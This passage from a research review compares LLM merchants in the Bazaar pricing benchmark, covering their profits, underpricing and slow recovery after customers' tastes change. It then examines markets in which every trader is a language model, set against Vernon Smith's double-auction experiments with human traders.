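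Before each offer, the merchant can look up its costs, its notes on that customer and its overall strategy. After the auction, it sees the winner's offer, with the price rounded to the nearest dollar, but not its rivals' losing offers. It then rewrites its notes on the customer and, at the end of the round, its overall strategy. A game of about 80 rounds involves roughly 1,850 auctions and 3,800 calls to the model.

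Customers' tastes stay the same for the first 30 rounds. Between rounds 31 and 40, twelve customers change, each in a randomly chosen round. The change swaps how much the customer cares about two attributes, so someone who cared about A and not C now cares about C and not A. The other twelve never change. Those who change then stay in the market for another 40 rounds.

### One customer in one round

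Suppose a customer values a high level of B and a fairly high level of C, and cares little about A. The table uses the benchmark's standard value curves and leaves out the small random differences between customers.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's value for A | $0 | $1 | $1.50 | $1.80 | $2 |
| Customer's value for B | $0 | $2 | $4 | $7 | $13 |
| Customer's value for C | $0 | $2 | $6 | $10 | $11 |
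| LLM merchant's cost, any attribute | $0 | $0.75 | $2.25 | $4.50 | $9 |

The merchant's best choice for each attribute is the level whose value exceeds its cost by the most. That gives level 1 of A, level 4 of B and level 3 of C, or (1, 4, 3). This product is worth $24 to the customer and costs $84.25 to make. If the merchant has been winning this customer for a while, all three rivals have cut their margins to the $1 minimum, and the offers might look like this:

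| Merchant | Product | Value to customer | Price | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | (1, 4, 3) | $24 | $86.00 | −$62.00 |
| B specialist | (0, 4, 0) | $13 | $75.80 | −$62.80 |
| C specialist | (0, 0, 4) | $11 | $75.80 | −$64.80 |
| A specialist | (4, 0, 0) | $2 | $75.80 | −$73.80 |

The LLM merchant makes the sale and earns $1.75. At $87 it would have lost to the B specialist, and at $85 it would have earned only 75 cents. Every score is negative because no product is worth its $70 base cost to any customer, but customers always take the best of the four offers.

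The hindsight benchmark uses the customer's tastes and the rivals' offers in that round to set a price just under $86.80, which earns $2.55. If the merchant charges $85, the missing $1.80 counts as underpricing, and if it charges $87, the whole $2.55 counts as a lost sale. Winning also makes later sales less profitable, because the merchant's wins soon bring the rivals' margins down to their minimum. At the rivals' opening margins of $3, the merchant could have charged $88 and earned $3.75.

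If the customer's tastes for A and C swap, the old product is worth only $16.80. To beat the B specialist, the merchant would have to sell it for less than $79.60, almost $5 below cost, which the rules forbid. The best product is now (3, 4, 1), which costs the same to make and sells for the same $86. The merchant can therefore win the customer back by changing the product, but not by cutting the price.

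The merchant sees only that it lost to (0, 4, 0) at $76. This result contains information about the customer's tastes, though it might look like a rival's discount. The customer preferred level 4 of B for $76 to the same level of B with some A and C for $86, so the added A and C must be worth less than about $10 to the customer. If the merchant has noted that level 3 of C alone is worth $10, that estimate is out of date, whatever the rival did.

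### Which models made money

Ahmed and colleagues tested 11 models, several at more than one level of reasoning effort. They ran most entries ten times. The table shows average results per game for a selection of entries.

| Merchant | Profit | Auctions won | Profit per sale | Share of hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | $2,976 | 67.8% | $2.39 | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort (3 runs) | $2,693 | 77.4% | $1.91 | 30.7% |
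| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | 77.9% | $1.83 | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76.0% | $1.38 | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $1,677 | 66.6% | $1.37 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.3 | $1,536 | 66.4% | $1.26 | 16.3% |
| Thompson sampling | $1,426 | 66.4% | $1.17 | not given |
| EXP4 | $1,023 | 35.5% | $1.57 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7, default | $1,001 | 55.1% | $0.99 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning (default) | $266 | 36.2% | $0.40 | 2.5% |

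Statistical tests showed no clear difference among the top five entries, which include two more settings of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made similar profits, but Gemini won more customers and Opus earned more from each. Across all entries, profit correlated at 0.99 with profit per sale and at 0.88 with win rate. Both correlations were bound to be high because profit is the number of sales times the profit per sale. The first is higher mainly because profit per sale varied sixfold across models, while win rate varied only about twofold.

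Thompson sampling, which ignores how much each sale earns, still beat about half of the models at their default settings. A version that learned from profit might well have beaten more of them. EXP4 won about as few auctions as GPT-5.4 without reasoning but made almost four times as much money, because it used partly random margins of up to $12.

The ranking also depends on the customers. Ahmed and colleagues ran two smaller 30-round tests in which tastes did not change, with three runs per model in each. When two-thirds of the customers suited the specialists, Gemini earned $297, GPT-5.4 with high effort $234 and Opus 4.6 $202. When every customer suited the generalist, Gemini and Opus each earned about $4,000 in total and more than $6 per sale, while GPT-5.4 earned $1,320 in total and $2.50 per sale.

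### Lost sales and low prices

No merchant earned more than about a third of the hindsight optimum. Some of that gap was unavoidable without foresight, as in the earlier bidding example. The merchant also has to charge whole dollars, while the formula for the optimum allows any price. This restriction costs about 50 cents per sale on average, which accounts for roughly $700 of the $4,264 Gemini lost to underpricing.

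Ahmed and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced the share of the shortfall that came from lost sales and increased the share from underpricing. Lost sales made up 72% of GPT-5.4's shortfall without reasoning and 24% with high reasoning effort. The last column below shows the underpricing divided by the approximate number of sales.

| Model and reasoning effort | Shortfall from lost sales | Shortfall from underpricing | Underpricing per sale |
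|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | $7,703 | $3,054 | $4.60 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | $3,440 | $4,973 | $4.40 |
| GPT-5.4, high | $1,570 | $5,058 | $3.60 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | $3,622 | $4,839 | $4.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high | $1,573 | $5,266 | $3.70 |
| GPT-5.5, highest (3 runs) | $1,450 | $4,476 | $3.20 |

More reasoning did not make the models worse at pricing. GPT-5.4's total underpricing rose because it made twice as many sales, but its underpricing per sale fell. It captured 8% of the possible profit on its sales without reasoning and 28% with high reasoning effort. Finding a product the customer wants seems to take less reasoning than finding the highest price the customer will pay.

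The feedback makes the second task harder because a merchant that wins at $85 doesn't learn whether $86 would also have won. It has to risk a sale to find out. In the worked example, a failed test at $86 would cost 75 cents once, while a successful one would add $1 to every later sale. With 40 rounds left and stable rivals, the test is worth making even with a 2% chance of success. Merchants that underprice by several dollars per sale are therefore experimenting far too little.

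### What the merchants cost to run

The profits above leave out what the model providers charge. Ahmed and colleagues estimated these charges from list prices, assuming no discount for text the model has already processed.

| Merchant | Simulated profit | Cost of one game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | $186 | $2,428 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | $2,976 | $890 | $2,086 |
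| GPT-5.3 | $1,536 | $26 | $1,510 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $1,677 | $1,295 | $382 |

Thompson sampling costs almost nothing to run, so its $1,426 puts it well ahead of Opus 4.5 on this measure and close to GPT-5.3. The model rereads its growing conversation with each customer in every round, and this input typically makes up more than 90% of the bill. Opus 4.6 cost about 48 cents per auction and Gemini about 10 cents. These costs matter a great deal to a merchant that earns $2 on an $85 product but would hardly matter to one that earns $200 on an $8,500 product. A designer could cut the bill by calling the model only after a loss and repeating the last offer otherwise.

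### How well sales recovered

Every model lost sales immediately after its customers' tastes changed. The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the win rate among these customers about 30 to 39 rounds after the change and the rate in rounds 26 to 30.

| Model | Average change in win rate | Worst result for one kind of swap | Best result for one kind of swap |
|---|---|---|---|
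| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 | −1.2 (B and C) | +11.2 (A and C) |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | +1.4 | −8.3 (B and C) | +8.3 (A and C) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.1 | −5.0 (B and C) | 0.0 (A and B) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.9 | −23.3 (A and C) | +1.7 (B and C) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −13.4 | −16.7 (B and C) | −11.7 (both others) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −19.2 | −23.3 (B and C) | −12.5 (A and C) |
| GPT-5.3 | −19.2 | −24.2 (B and C) | −10.8 (A and B) |

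GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 had improved fastest over the first 30 rounds, gaining 46 and 40 points of win rate. Ahmed and colleagues infer that models have difficulty revising strong beliefs. This is plausible, but two models at the bottom of a list of seven are weak evidence for a general trade-off. The measure also favours models that had lower win rates before the swap. Grok 4.1 Reasoning appears to recover fully, yet it won only 57.8% of auctions over the whole game. Gemini's recovery is more impressive because it also had the highest overall win rate. The results for each kind of swap come from only four customers, which may be why Opus 4.6 lost 23 points after one kind and gained 2 after another.

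Failing to recover from the change in demand cost surprisingly little money. The customers whose preferences changed account for about 480 auctions after the change, so a win rate 19 points lower means about 90 lost sales. For GPT-5.3, that is roughly $115 out of a total profit of $1,536, not counting the steeper losses just after the change. Opus 4.6 could therefore lead on profit despite recovering poorly. It might not keep that lead if tastes changed every 20 rounds.

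Thompson sampling never discounts old results, but it still returned to its earlier win rate of 78% after about 30 rounds. The best language models took between 5 and 15 rounds, while GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 were still far below their earlier win rates after 30 rounds.

### Noticing a loss and finding its cause

The merchants recorded the losses in their notes within a few rounds. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty was revising their beliefs. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with customer 11, who had bought (4, 0, 3) at $85 in 30 of the first 34 rounds. By round 30, Sonnet was calling this its "permanently locked-in optimal strategy".

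The customer's tastes for A and B then swapped. Sonnet described the first loss as an anomaly and cut its price by $1, the most it could cut without selling below cost. After five losses it concluded that its rivals must have lower base costs. It went back to the old product at the lowest permitted price and won none of the 35 rounds after the swap.

This strategy, which earned $1.50 per sale, may have been poor even before the change. In a run with the same random seed, Opus 4.6 noted that customer 11 bought (3, 3, 3) at $94, for a profit of $10.50. After a long series of wins, Sonnet had no reason to look for a better strategy.

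GPT-5.3 kept experimenting but tried too few kinds of product. In five runs with customer 5, it tried single-attribute products such as (4, 0, 0) after the change and never the best product, (3, 1, 3). Making (4, 0, 0) costs the LLM merchant $79, while the A specialist can sell it for about $76. By the standard value curves, (3, 1, 3) could have sold for about $85 at a profit of about $5.

Opus 4.5 treated its first loss after 21 straight wins as an anomaly, and considered a change in tastes only three rounds later. In Bazaar, customers choose without any randomness, and rivals that have lost 21 times in a row are already at their minimum margin. If a merchant repeats an offer that has won that many times and loses, the customer's tastes must have changed, even though a single loss would be weak evidence in most markets. Opus 4.5 did not know its rivals' pricing rule, but the long run of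 identical results suggested that chance played little part.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI (2026)* reports that an AI agent for training other models adopted all 22 suggestions for improving its current training method and none of the 21 that called for a different method. Sonnet's small price cut was likewise an adjustment within a strategy that no longer worked.

Sonnet and GPT-5.3 did change their beliefs, but they settled on the wrong explanation or searched in the wrong place. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured this more systematically with agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The researchers took tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, broke an assumption behind the solution, for example by making a folder read-only, and checked that the task was still solvable. On the largest set of tasks, the average success rate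 of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Found the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed the change equally often. Grok's recognition rate was 33 points higher than its revision rate, and about 25 of those points were lost before it found the cause. When the instructions stated what had changed, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, which also suggests that diagnosis was the harder step. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, because Singh and colleagues built the tasks from its solutions and used it to judge the runs. Researchers could run a similar test in Bazaar by telling the merchant that a customer's tastes had changed but not how. If Sonnet then recovered, its problem was the wrong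 diagnosis, whereas continued failure by GPT-5.3 would mean that its problem was the search for a new product.

### Rigid notes and neglected customers

Opus 4.6 wrote its strategy as a list of products and prices for all 24 customers, with the instruction "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE ANYTHING". This protected its margins while tastes were stable but discouraged it from testing alternatives. Gemini wrote much shorter strategies. At round 30 of one run, it planned to keep 23 winning offers and try two specific changes for the one customer it was losing.

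Gemini and Grok 4.1 Reasoning wrote some of the shortest strategies and had the two best recoveries, but they differ from the other models in many other ways, so this does not show that short notes help. An experimenter could test this by limiting the length of one model's notes, or by requiring it to record what result would prove each belief wrong. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a somewhat similar system that stores rules about its surroundings, drops a rule when contrary evidence accumulates, and starts experimenting again. In a simple grid world where the key that opened the door changed without notice, the system solved most tasks both before and after the change.

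Some merchants gave up on customers. In one run, Grok 4.1 Reasoning made serious offers to only eight of the 24 customers by round 40, and offered the rest a product with every attribute at level 0, priced at cost, which earns nothing even if it wins. Ahmed and colleagues report this pattern across Grok's runs, but counted only 484 such offers in total. Neglecting 16 customers for 30 rounds would produce 480 in a single run, so Grok cannot have done this for long in most runs. Sonnet 4.6 made 934 of these offers, and in 59% of them it explicitly gave up on the customer in its reasoning.

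Dropping an unprofitable customer can be sensible, because four of the 24 customers suit the specialists. But a merchant that stops making real offers to a customer can't discover that the customer's tastes have changed in its favour. Each swap keeps the customer's total demand the same, so a merchant that had failed to find the right product before may find it easier to do so afterwards.

### Bandits, failing tools and a simulated downturn

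Language models can revise a belief quickly when the alternatives are few and familiar. In an experiment reported in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the rule linking pictures to correct answers reversed without warning. In both models and people, accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after the reversal and recovered after that one error. A Bazaar merchant has 124 other products to choose from, so recognising that the old one has failed doesn't tell it what to offer next.

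An explicit instruction can help some models switch. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several groups of equivalent tools and silently changed which group worked. A score from 0 to 1 measured how consistently an agent used the working group after each change. Telling agents to reuse the last tool that succeeded and switch after a failure had effects that varied widely between models.

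| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 had less difficulty than its low first score suggests. It often called several groups at once, including the working one, and so completed most tasks. A merchant cannot hedge this way because it can make each customer only one offer per round.

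Gradual change poses a different problem because no single result reveals it. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit task with four options that initially paid about 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. The average payoffs then drifted randomly and tended towards 50, so the best option's initial advantage over 50 halved about every 42 rounds. The 31 people who had played the same 300-round game had the lowest regret.

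The language models chose the apparently best option more and more often until about round 50, and only then began to adjust. Reasoning reduced their regret considerably and brought Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 close to the human level. But even the reasoning models rarely tried an option because they were uncertain about it, which is how a player discovers that a neglected option has improved. They beat three standard bandit algorithms, but those algorithms have their guarantees in stable settings, so a discounted bandit would have been a stronger opponent. The models are also much older than those in Bazaar.

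In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had models run the finances of a simulated lender for 132 months. Each month the agent could update the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. New money took one to six months to arrive, and the firm failed if its cash fell below zero, so the agent had to prepare for downturns before they arrived.

Fewer than one in five runs by the 11 models survived to the end. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened. The two human players, both experienced finance professionals, survived largely because they had built up more than $150 million in cash during the first 20 months. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recovered best in Bazaar, survived in half of its runs. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99.1% of its months and never survived. Qwen3.5-9B survived in 80% of its runs, while a version of Qwen3.5 with more than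 40 times as many parameters survived in 20%. With about five runs per model and only two human players, the exact ranking is uncertain.

A Bazaar merchant can recover from a mistake as soon as it finds a better offer. An advertiser with a fixed budget is closer to the lender, because it cannot reuse money it spent before conditions changed. Fast recovery in Bazaar is therefore limited evidence of how well a model would bid with a fixed budget.

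### How the market could be harder

Each rival in Bazaar is a specialist that always sells the same product and follows the same pricing rule. Every merchant sees the winning product and price, so a real competitor could copy a successful combination or undercut it with a similar one, but the specialists never do. The margins of more than $6 in the easier test market depend on this, and would probably shrink if a second generalist joined.

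The change in demand is also unusually simple, because it happens once for each customer and only swaps two sets of tastes. A merchant that suspected a swap could win back the customer in the worked example by trying at most three products: (4, 1, 3), (3, 4, 1) and (1, 3, 4). Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that gradual and repeated changes remain untested. Repeated changes would show whether a model learns to expect them, and gradual ones whether it notices a shift before it starts losing sales.

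The comparison with bandits favours the language models because the bandits update only on whether they won, while the LLM merchant also sees the winning offer and knows how customers score products. A numerical program could use the same information. Each loss shows that the customer preferred one known offer to another, which limits the possible values of 12 unknown numbers, one for each attribute level above zero. A program that estimated these numbers, gave old results less weight and aimed for profit would be a much better test of whether the task needs a language model.

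The published Bazaar results stop at Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and newer models may do much better or worse. Later versions often did worse at their default settings. Opus 4.7 earned $1,001, compared with $2,769 for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 earned $941, compared with $1,536 for GPT-5.3. Visa (2026) released a separate benchmark in November that tests 22 models as shoppers. The best model passed 82.2% of attempts and the worst passed 28.9%. However, these models have to find out what a customer wants through conversation, and they don't compete with rival merchants or set prices.

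The closest evidence on newer models comes from programming. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests 17 systems, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, as agents in software projects that change while they work. All 17 scored zero when the evidence they had gathered became outdated and they needed to check the current state before continuing, and again when a tool or its access rules changed partway through. Scores were much higher for some other changes, and GPT-6 Astra reached 57.3% when the change came indirectly from a collaborator. Updating code is very different from setting prices, but Sonnet made a comparable mistake when it relied on 30 past sales to a customer whose tastes had changed.

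## Markets in which every trader is a language model

In the Bazaar benchmark, one language model competed with three merchants that followed a fixed pricing rule. When language models make all the offers, each model's best price depends on how the others behave, and all of them may be adjusting at once. The most direct experiments on such markets use the continuous double auction, the format of most stock and commodity exchanges. Economists have studied this format in the laboratory for decades, so the models' results can be compared with those of human traders.

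### From a standing offer to a trade

In a continuous double auction, the best outstanding offers to buy and sell are the standing bid and the standing ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Under the rules that Struski and colleagues gave their language models, a round might begin like this:

| Turn | Trader | Offer | Standing bid | Standing ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer, value $2.50 | Bids $1.20 | $1.20 | none |
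| 2 | Seller, cost $1.50 | Asks $2.80 | $1.20 | $2.80 |
| 3 | Buyer, value $3.00 | Bids $1.90 | $1.90 | $2.80 |
| 4 | Seller, cost $1.00 | Asks $2.10 | $1.90 | $2.10 |
| 5 | Buyer, value $2.50 | Bids $1.80, too low to count | $1.90 | $2.10 |
| 6 | Buyer, value $3.25 | Bids $2.10 and buys at $2.10 | $1.90 | none |

The last buyer gains $1.15 and the seller gains $1.10, and both leave the market until the next round. The buyer could have bid $1.91 instead and gained $1.34 if a seller accepted. But another buyer might have taken the $2.10 ask first, or the round might have ended. If a failed bid would leave the buyer without a trade, bidding $1.91 is worthwhile only when it has at least an 86% chance of being accepted.

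### What people achieve

Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, ran markets of this kind with his students. Each buyer received a card with the highest price they could pay, and each seller a card with the lowest price they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Traders raised their hands and called out offers for five to ten minutes, then a new round began with the same cards.

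The language-model studies copy Smith's first test, which had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each trader's card showed a limit price, and the prices on each side ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so the competitive equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. Smith measured dispersion as the standard deviation of prices around the equilibrium price, divided by that price. It fell from 11.8% (about 24 cents) in the first round to 3.5% (about 7 cents) in the fifth. Eight of his ten tests showed a strong tendency towards equilibrium.

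Smith did not report efficiency, but it can be calculated for the last two rounds from his records of who traded. Six buyers had values of at least $2.00 and six sellers had costs of at most $2.00, and trades among them could create a total surplus of $7.50. In the fifth round, exactly these 12 people traded, so efficiency was 100%. In the fourth round, a buyer with a value of $1.75 and a seller with a cost of $2.25 also traded, which reduced efficiency to 93%.

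Smith also changed demand partway through some tests. In one, graduate students had brought dispersion down to 0.6. He then gave the buyers new cards, which raised the equilibrium price from about $3.13 to $3.45. The students could see that something had changed but not in which direction. Prices overshot to an average of $3.68, and two sellers whose costs were above the new equilibrium price were able to sell. Dispersion jumped to 9.4, then dropped to 4.3 in the next round as the average price fell to $3.52.

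### Three models in Smith's market

Struski and colleagues kept the cards fixed for all five rounds, so any change in a trader's best offer came from the other traders. They filled the market with copies of a single model and ran it ten times each with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On each turn, the software picked a random trader who had not yet traded in that round. The prompt contained the trader's own value or cost, the standing bid and ask, and all earlier offers, so every trader could adapt to the others.

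The table gives results for rounds 1 to 5 in order. The model figures are averages over ten runs, and the human figures come from Smith's single session.

| Traders | Trades | Average price, first and last round | Dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5, 5, 5, 7, 6 | $1.80, $2.03 | 11.8, 8.1, 5.2, 5.5, 3.5 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, 5.7, 5.7, 5.8, 6.2 | $2.33, $2.13 | 27.6, 18.2, 12.6, 13.6, 11.7 | 0.79, 0.86, 0.89, 0.89, 0.91 |
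| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, 4.6, 3.9, 3.3, 4.1 | $1.94, $2.24 | 24.7, 20.6, 25.7, 20.9, 28.1 | 0.83, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58, 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, 3.8, 3.0, 2.2, 3.5 | $2.00, $1.82 | 20.1, 22.1, 18.6, 18.8, 15.6 | 0.47, 0.59, 0.56, 0.36, 0.67 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini moved towards equilibrium in a pattern at all like the human one, but its dispersion in the last round was about the same as the students' in their first. Gemini's market began well and then lost trades. GPT-5.4's efficiency stayed between 0.36 and 0.67.

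The models lost surplus in different ways. A trade between a randomly chosen buyer and seller from the 12 who should trade creates $1.25 on average, a sixth of the maximum. If chance decided which of them traded, efficiency would equal the number of trades divided by six. For GPT-5.4, this gives 0.43, 0.63, 0.50, 0.37 and 0.58, fairly close to the actual results, so it lost surplus mainly by making too few trades. GPT-5.4 mini made almost as many trades as it should have, but its efficiency was below this estimate because some of the wrong buyers and sellers traded. It averaged 6.2 trades in the last round, more than the six that should occur, so some buyers with values below $2.00 and some sellers with costs above $2.00 must have traded.

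### One cent at a time

Most of the models' offers improved on the standing one by a single cent. Such a small improvement keeps as much profit as possible if the offer succeeds, but other traders can easily outbid it. It also means the spread closes very slowly. The models differed in how large a spread they would accept. Gemini typically gave up about 50 cents to complete a trade, while GPT-5.4 almost always waited until the spread was close to zero.

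The first offer in a market also had a surprisingly strong effect on the other side. When a GPT-5.4 seller opened, the first buyer to respond almost always bid its full value. When a buyer opened, the first seller to respond likewise asked only its cost. Suppose a seller opens at $3.00 and a buyer with a value of $2.50 bids $2.50. A seller with a cost of $1.00 could accept and earn $1.50 immediately. If it asks $2.99 instead, and sellers keep undercutting each other by one cent, they need 50 cuts to reach the $2.50 already bid.

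This behaviour could also help explain why GPT-5.4's prices stayed dispersed. If the first buyer to respond had a value of $1.50, the bidding would start a dollar lower. The price would then depend partly on which trader the software happened to pick.

With GPT-5.4 mini, buyers and sellers behaved differently even though their cards were mirror images. More than 90% of sellers' improvements were one cent, while nearly 40% of buyers' improvements were over 25 cents. Sellers submitted about three times as many offers as buyers, and a much smaller share of sellers' offers led to a trade. Buyers who concede in larger steps than sellers would tend to pay more, and the average price was above $2.00 in every round. The rising energy price may have had a similar cause, although GPT-5.4's prices were mostly below $2.00.

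Of the three models, only Gemini's written reasoning was available. It used more words about strategy and maximising profit when improving an offer by a cent, and more words such as "secure" and "immediate" when accepting a standing offer. Struski and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Gemini was more willing than GPT-5.4 mini to accept a standing offer, yet it completed fewer trades in every round, so willingness alone cannot explain how many trades a model completes. The study does not explain why Gemini traded less after the first round.

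Random traders would rarely have gotten stuck like this, because a random bid often crosses the spread. But even with good matching rules, a market's results depend partly on how traders behave. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Gode and Sunder's random traders did much worse when they could trade at a loss. GPT-5.4's markets did badly because traders held out for the last cent.

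### The limit on turns

Each round lasted at most 300 turns. With 22 traders, that is about 14 turns each if nobody trades. Closing a $1.50 spread one cent at a time takes 150 improvements, and some turns go to traders who cannot improve on the standing offer without a loss. One slow negotiation could therefore use up most of a round.

The prompt mentioned a limit on orders but did not give its size, so a trader could not work out how risky it was to wait. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might have produced more trades. They argue that slow convergence still harms a market, which loses surplus and has less reliable prices until it reaches equilibrium. That is reasonable, but 300 turns is an arbitrary length. The low trade count is therefore weaker evidence than the price dispersion, which a longer round would not necessarily reduce.

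Smith's students also had more reason to complete a trade. He told them that trading at the price on their card, for no profit, was better than not trading. The models' prompt told them to maximise profit and left them to decide how much risk to take. Smith called for final offers before closing each round, but the models got no warning. His students could also respond to an attractive offer at once, while a model had to wait for the software to pick it.

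These differences could matter a good deal. In another of Smith's tests, every seller had a cost of $3.10, and prices stayed about 20 cents above that. When he repeated it with real profits and a bonus of about five cents per trade, every trade in the third round was at exactly $3.10. An experimenter could offer the models the same bonus, or tell them how many turns remain. If GPT-5.4 then traded normally, its earlier results would mostly reflect the instructions.

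### Why the smaller model's result says little about size

The market of GPT-5.4 mini traders was the most efficient, but the study compared only two models from one company and one from another. Models of different sizes also differ in their training and default settings. In Bazaar, GPT-5.4 earned far less at its default setting, which uses no reasoning, than at high reasoning effort. Struski and colleagues also used default settings, so GPT-5.4 may have performed poorly because it did not reason before making offers. Testing each model at several levels of reasoning effort would help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of size, which Struski and colleagues say needs its own experiment.

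A model that produces an efficient market is not necessarily a successful trader. Holding out is costly when everyone does it, but it can be profitable against impatient traders. A GPT-5.4 seller might earn more than a GPT-5.4 mini seller when facing GPT-5.4 mini buyers, which often raised their bids by more than 25 cents. Every market contained copies of only one model, so the results don't show which model a firm should choose.

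### The earlier test with GPT-4

Jia and Yuan had already run Smith's first test with 22 copies of GPT-4 in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024). They checked whether prices settled at $2.00 and concluded that language models could not reach equilibrium. The traders completed six trades in four of the five rounds and five trades in the other, at average prices between $2.02 and $2.20.

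The conclusion is based on a "coefficient of convergence" that the paper takes from Smith but appears to calculate differently. The printed values (4.17, 20.00, 11.33, 11.83 and 2.67) match the distance in cents between each round's average price and the equilibrium price of $2.00. Smith's coefficient measures how far individual prices lie from equilibrium. If one trade takes place at $1.50 and another at $2.50, the average is $2.00 and the distance is zero, but Smith's coefficient is 25.

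The average price among Smith's students was 20, 14, 2, 3 and 3 cents away from $2.00. GPT-4 finished about as close as they did, though its path was less steady. Smith's coefficient for GPT-4 might still be high, but the averages don't show it. The results also appear to come from one run, which is not enough to establish that a model cannot converge.

Jia and Yuan attribute the lack of convergence to the models not adjusting to past outcomes, but their study did not test this explanation separately. The traders could have adapted to one another, because they received the previous round's transactions. A round ended only after three final calls had produced no new offers, which helped traders complete trades. This may partly explain why GPT-4 made almost twice as many trades as GPT-5.4 did in the later study, although the two studies also matched offers differently.

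### Other rules for the same traders

A call market, like the energy market, matches all offers at a single price, so traders cannot haggle one cent at a time. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) tested LLM traders under five sets of market rules and found that call markets realised 88.6% of the possible surplus, compared with 71.5% for continuous double auctions and 56.4% for bargaining in pairs.

The number of trades differed much less, averaging 2.55 out of a possible three per period in call markets and 2.42 in continuous ones. The call market's larger advantage in surplus suggests that the traders with the most to gain were more likely to trade there. A call market ranks all the offers before any trade takes place, so those traders usually get priority. In a continuous market, a buyer with a low value can take a good offer before a buyer with a higher value gets a turn. Sellers received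 more of the surplus than buyers under both sets of rules.

*BLAST* (Abognah and Basir, 2026) studied a smaller market with one seller. The seller offered 25 blocks of radio spectrum to three buyers through posted prices, first-price auctions or second-price auctions. All four traders used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which analysed past trades, made a plan and then carried it out. The planning instructions included advice from auction theory, such as to bid close to one's value in second-price auctions.

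Traders in the comparison market followed simple formulas. In first-price auctions, for instance, buyers bid below their values according to the standard equilibrium formula. The table uses the paper's measure of efficiency.

| Buyers' values per megahertz | Format | LLM traders | Formula traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $15 and $20 | Posted price | 53.4% | 57.1% |
| $10, $15 and $20 | First-price | 48.1% | 56.6% |
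| $10, $15 and $20 | Second-price | 64.9% | 55.4% |
| All $20 | Posted price | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| All $20 | First-price | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| All $20 | Second-price | 71.0% | 75.0% |

The LLM traders did better in one of the six comparisons, equally well in two and worse in three. These results do not support the abstract's general claim that they increased welfare. Their one clear success, in second-price auctions with unequal buyers, may be due to chance, because each figure appears to come from a single run.

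The score of 75% also understates the result, because the paper's benchmark includes the buyers' value for the spectrum without subtracting what it was worth to the seller. The reported totals imply that the seller valued it at $5 per megahertz, so selling every block to a buyer who valued it at $20 would score only 75%. With equal buyers, the formulas therefore achieved the best possible result in all three formats.

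Abognah and Basir call the formula traders more stable because their activity and efficiency varied less. In the second-price auctions with equal buyers, the LLM market recorded 103 transactions, including some failed attempts to sell, while the formula market recorded 25. The study does not measure whether prices settled. The LLM traders could adapt to one another by reading past trades, while the formula traders ignored past prices. The two kinds never traded in the same market, so the results cannot show whether an LLM buyer would outbid or earn more than a buyer using a formula.

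### Assets that traders can resell

Smith's buyers could not resell what they bought, so they had no reason to pay more than it was worth to them. Shares can be resold, so a trader may pay more than they are worth, expecting to sell them later for even more. If enough traders do this, the price can rise far above the shares' fundamental value, which is the value of the payments they will bring their owner. In these experiments, stability usually means that the price stays near that value.

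In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets in which 20 copies of one model traded a share. The share paid an average dividend of 0.70 per period and cash earned 5% interest, so the share's fundamental value was 0.70/0.05 = 14. The exchange set one price per period from the models' orders, and after 30 periods the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The models could adapt by writing plans and insights to use in later periods.

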